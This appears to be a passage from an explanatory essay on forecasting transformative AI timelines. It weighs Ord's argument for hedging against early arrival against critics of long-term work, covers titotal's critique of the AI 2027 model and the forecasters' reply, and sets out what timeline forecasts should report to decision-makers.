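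Uncertainty doesn't entitle officials to pick whichever date they like. Ord compares an official who does this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord also doesn't think officials can wait for the uncertainty to resolve, because it will probably last until the events arrive.

Ord therefore recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival. People who already work on AI risk hedge heavily, but he suspects that they neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding organisations, training students and doing foundational research.

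Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This calculation uses only the early part of his forecast, so he would still get 80% if he replaced the 100 years at the top of his interval with 60 or 600.

Another reason to discount work that pays off later is that fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, which makes immediate work more valuable. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that the work arrives too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for timelines.

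Long timelines also change which plans make sense. The leading AI companies, the politics of AI and the supply of chips could all be different by 2035, which would make plans based on current conditions much less useful. People who confidently predicted early arrival might also have lost credibility by then.

Critics accept the wide distribution but reject the conclusion about long-term work. They argue that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI arrives late, while a ten-year project may achieve nothing if AI arrives early. Short-timeline work is also easier to plan, since less of the world will have changed. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that such work is more concrete and more neglected, but still favoured a balanced portfolio.

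The foundation example, where early preparation keeps only a fifth of its value after year ten, gives a rough idea of how much transfer matters. Suppose early preparation were instead worth 8 in all the later cases, as much as ten-year work in the original table. Early preparation would then beat the split once the chance of arrival within ten years passed 52%, rather than 62.5%. At the 40% that both forecasts give, the foundation should still split its budget. Better transfer helps the critics' case, but in this example they also need a high probability of early arrival.

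They might get the same result by arguing that each unit of effort achieves more if timelines are short. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this effect leverage and treats it separately from probability. If short timelines have a 20% chance, effort aimed at them needs four times the leverage of effort aimed at the other 80% to be worth as much. The paper, a self-described rough note, argues that the usual case for higher leverage omits major considerations against it.

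### Should anyone act on a weakly supported model?

titotal's critique of AI 2027 went beyond the model's technical faults. As a physicist, titotal expects a model to have strong conceptual support or a good match with existing data before anyone makes decisions from it, and judged that this one had neither. The strongest objection was to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, because precise dates would only encourage overconfidence, and advised readers to look for plans that can survive extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if they turned out to be wrong.

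AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that people can't avoid decisions that depend on timelines. Lifland's example is whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Someone who puts a 10% chance on AGI arriving before graduation might reasonably still go. Dismissing AGI as too speculative in effect assumes that it is far away, while avoiding all such commitments assumes that it may be near. Since everyone relies on some estimate, the forecasters think a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Publishing the model also lets other people find its mistakes.

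They agree with titotal about seeking robust plans but think that these must include plans for short timelines. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't determine a decision by itself. Lifland points out that it could mean giving equal probability to each of the next thousand years, or giving at least some weight to AI companies' own short forecasts. The first interpretation implies a 1% chance of arrival within ten years, which in the original foundation example would mean spending nothing on early preparation.

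How much the dispute over the model matters depends on the decision being made. With Lifland's settings, fixing the errors that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few smaller changes, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. That drop should have changed the mind of someone who would leave university if the chance were above 40%, but it should not have affected a government that would write an emergency plan at 10%.

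titotal's objection is therefore most persuasive for decisions that are costly, hard to reverse and close to a switch point. It is much weaker for cheap precautions, where even a poor model can show that the probability isn't negligible. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, accepts much of the critique but defends using such models. It describes running the AI 2027 code with the chance of the disputed growth curve set to about zero, which is a simple way for a sceptical reader to find out how much depends on it.

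### What a forecast should report

A single date hides most of what a decision-maker needs. Ord notes that people hear "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years", although the forecast he was describing gave a 10% chance to less than one year and a 10% chance to more than 25. Percentiles are better, but they don't show which numbers would change with a different tail. For the foundation, a useful summary could be as short as this:

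| Output | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 40% | 40% |
| Median | 13 years | 13 years |
| Upper quartile | 25 years | 25 years |
| Chance of more than 40 years, or never | 2% | 20% |
| Best plan if L is 8 | Split | Split |
| Best plan if L is 100 | Split | Ten-year work |

Forecasters can't list every reader's options, but they can publish the simulation results or a calculator so that readers can find the points at which they would switch from one option to another.

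Decision-makers should report the probability that the milestone is never reached separately from the probability that it is reached very late, and say whether the model produced the "never" figure or someone entered it. The two cases need different responses, because a reserve kept for AI would be useful if AI arrived in 2120 but wasted if it never did. If a forecast leaves out simulations that never reach the milestone, decision-makers should report the share left out alongside the percentiles.

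Forecasters should present results from before and after any adjustment by judgement side by side. Lifland's adjustment in December 2025, for example, mostly moved the late end of his forecast. A reader deciding about the next decade could largely ignore it, but someone planning for the 2080s would need to know the reasons for it.
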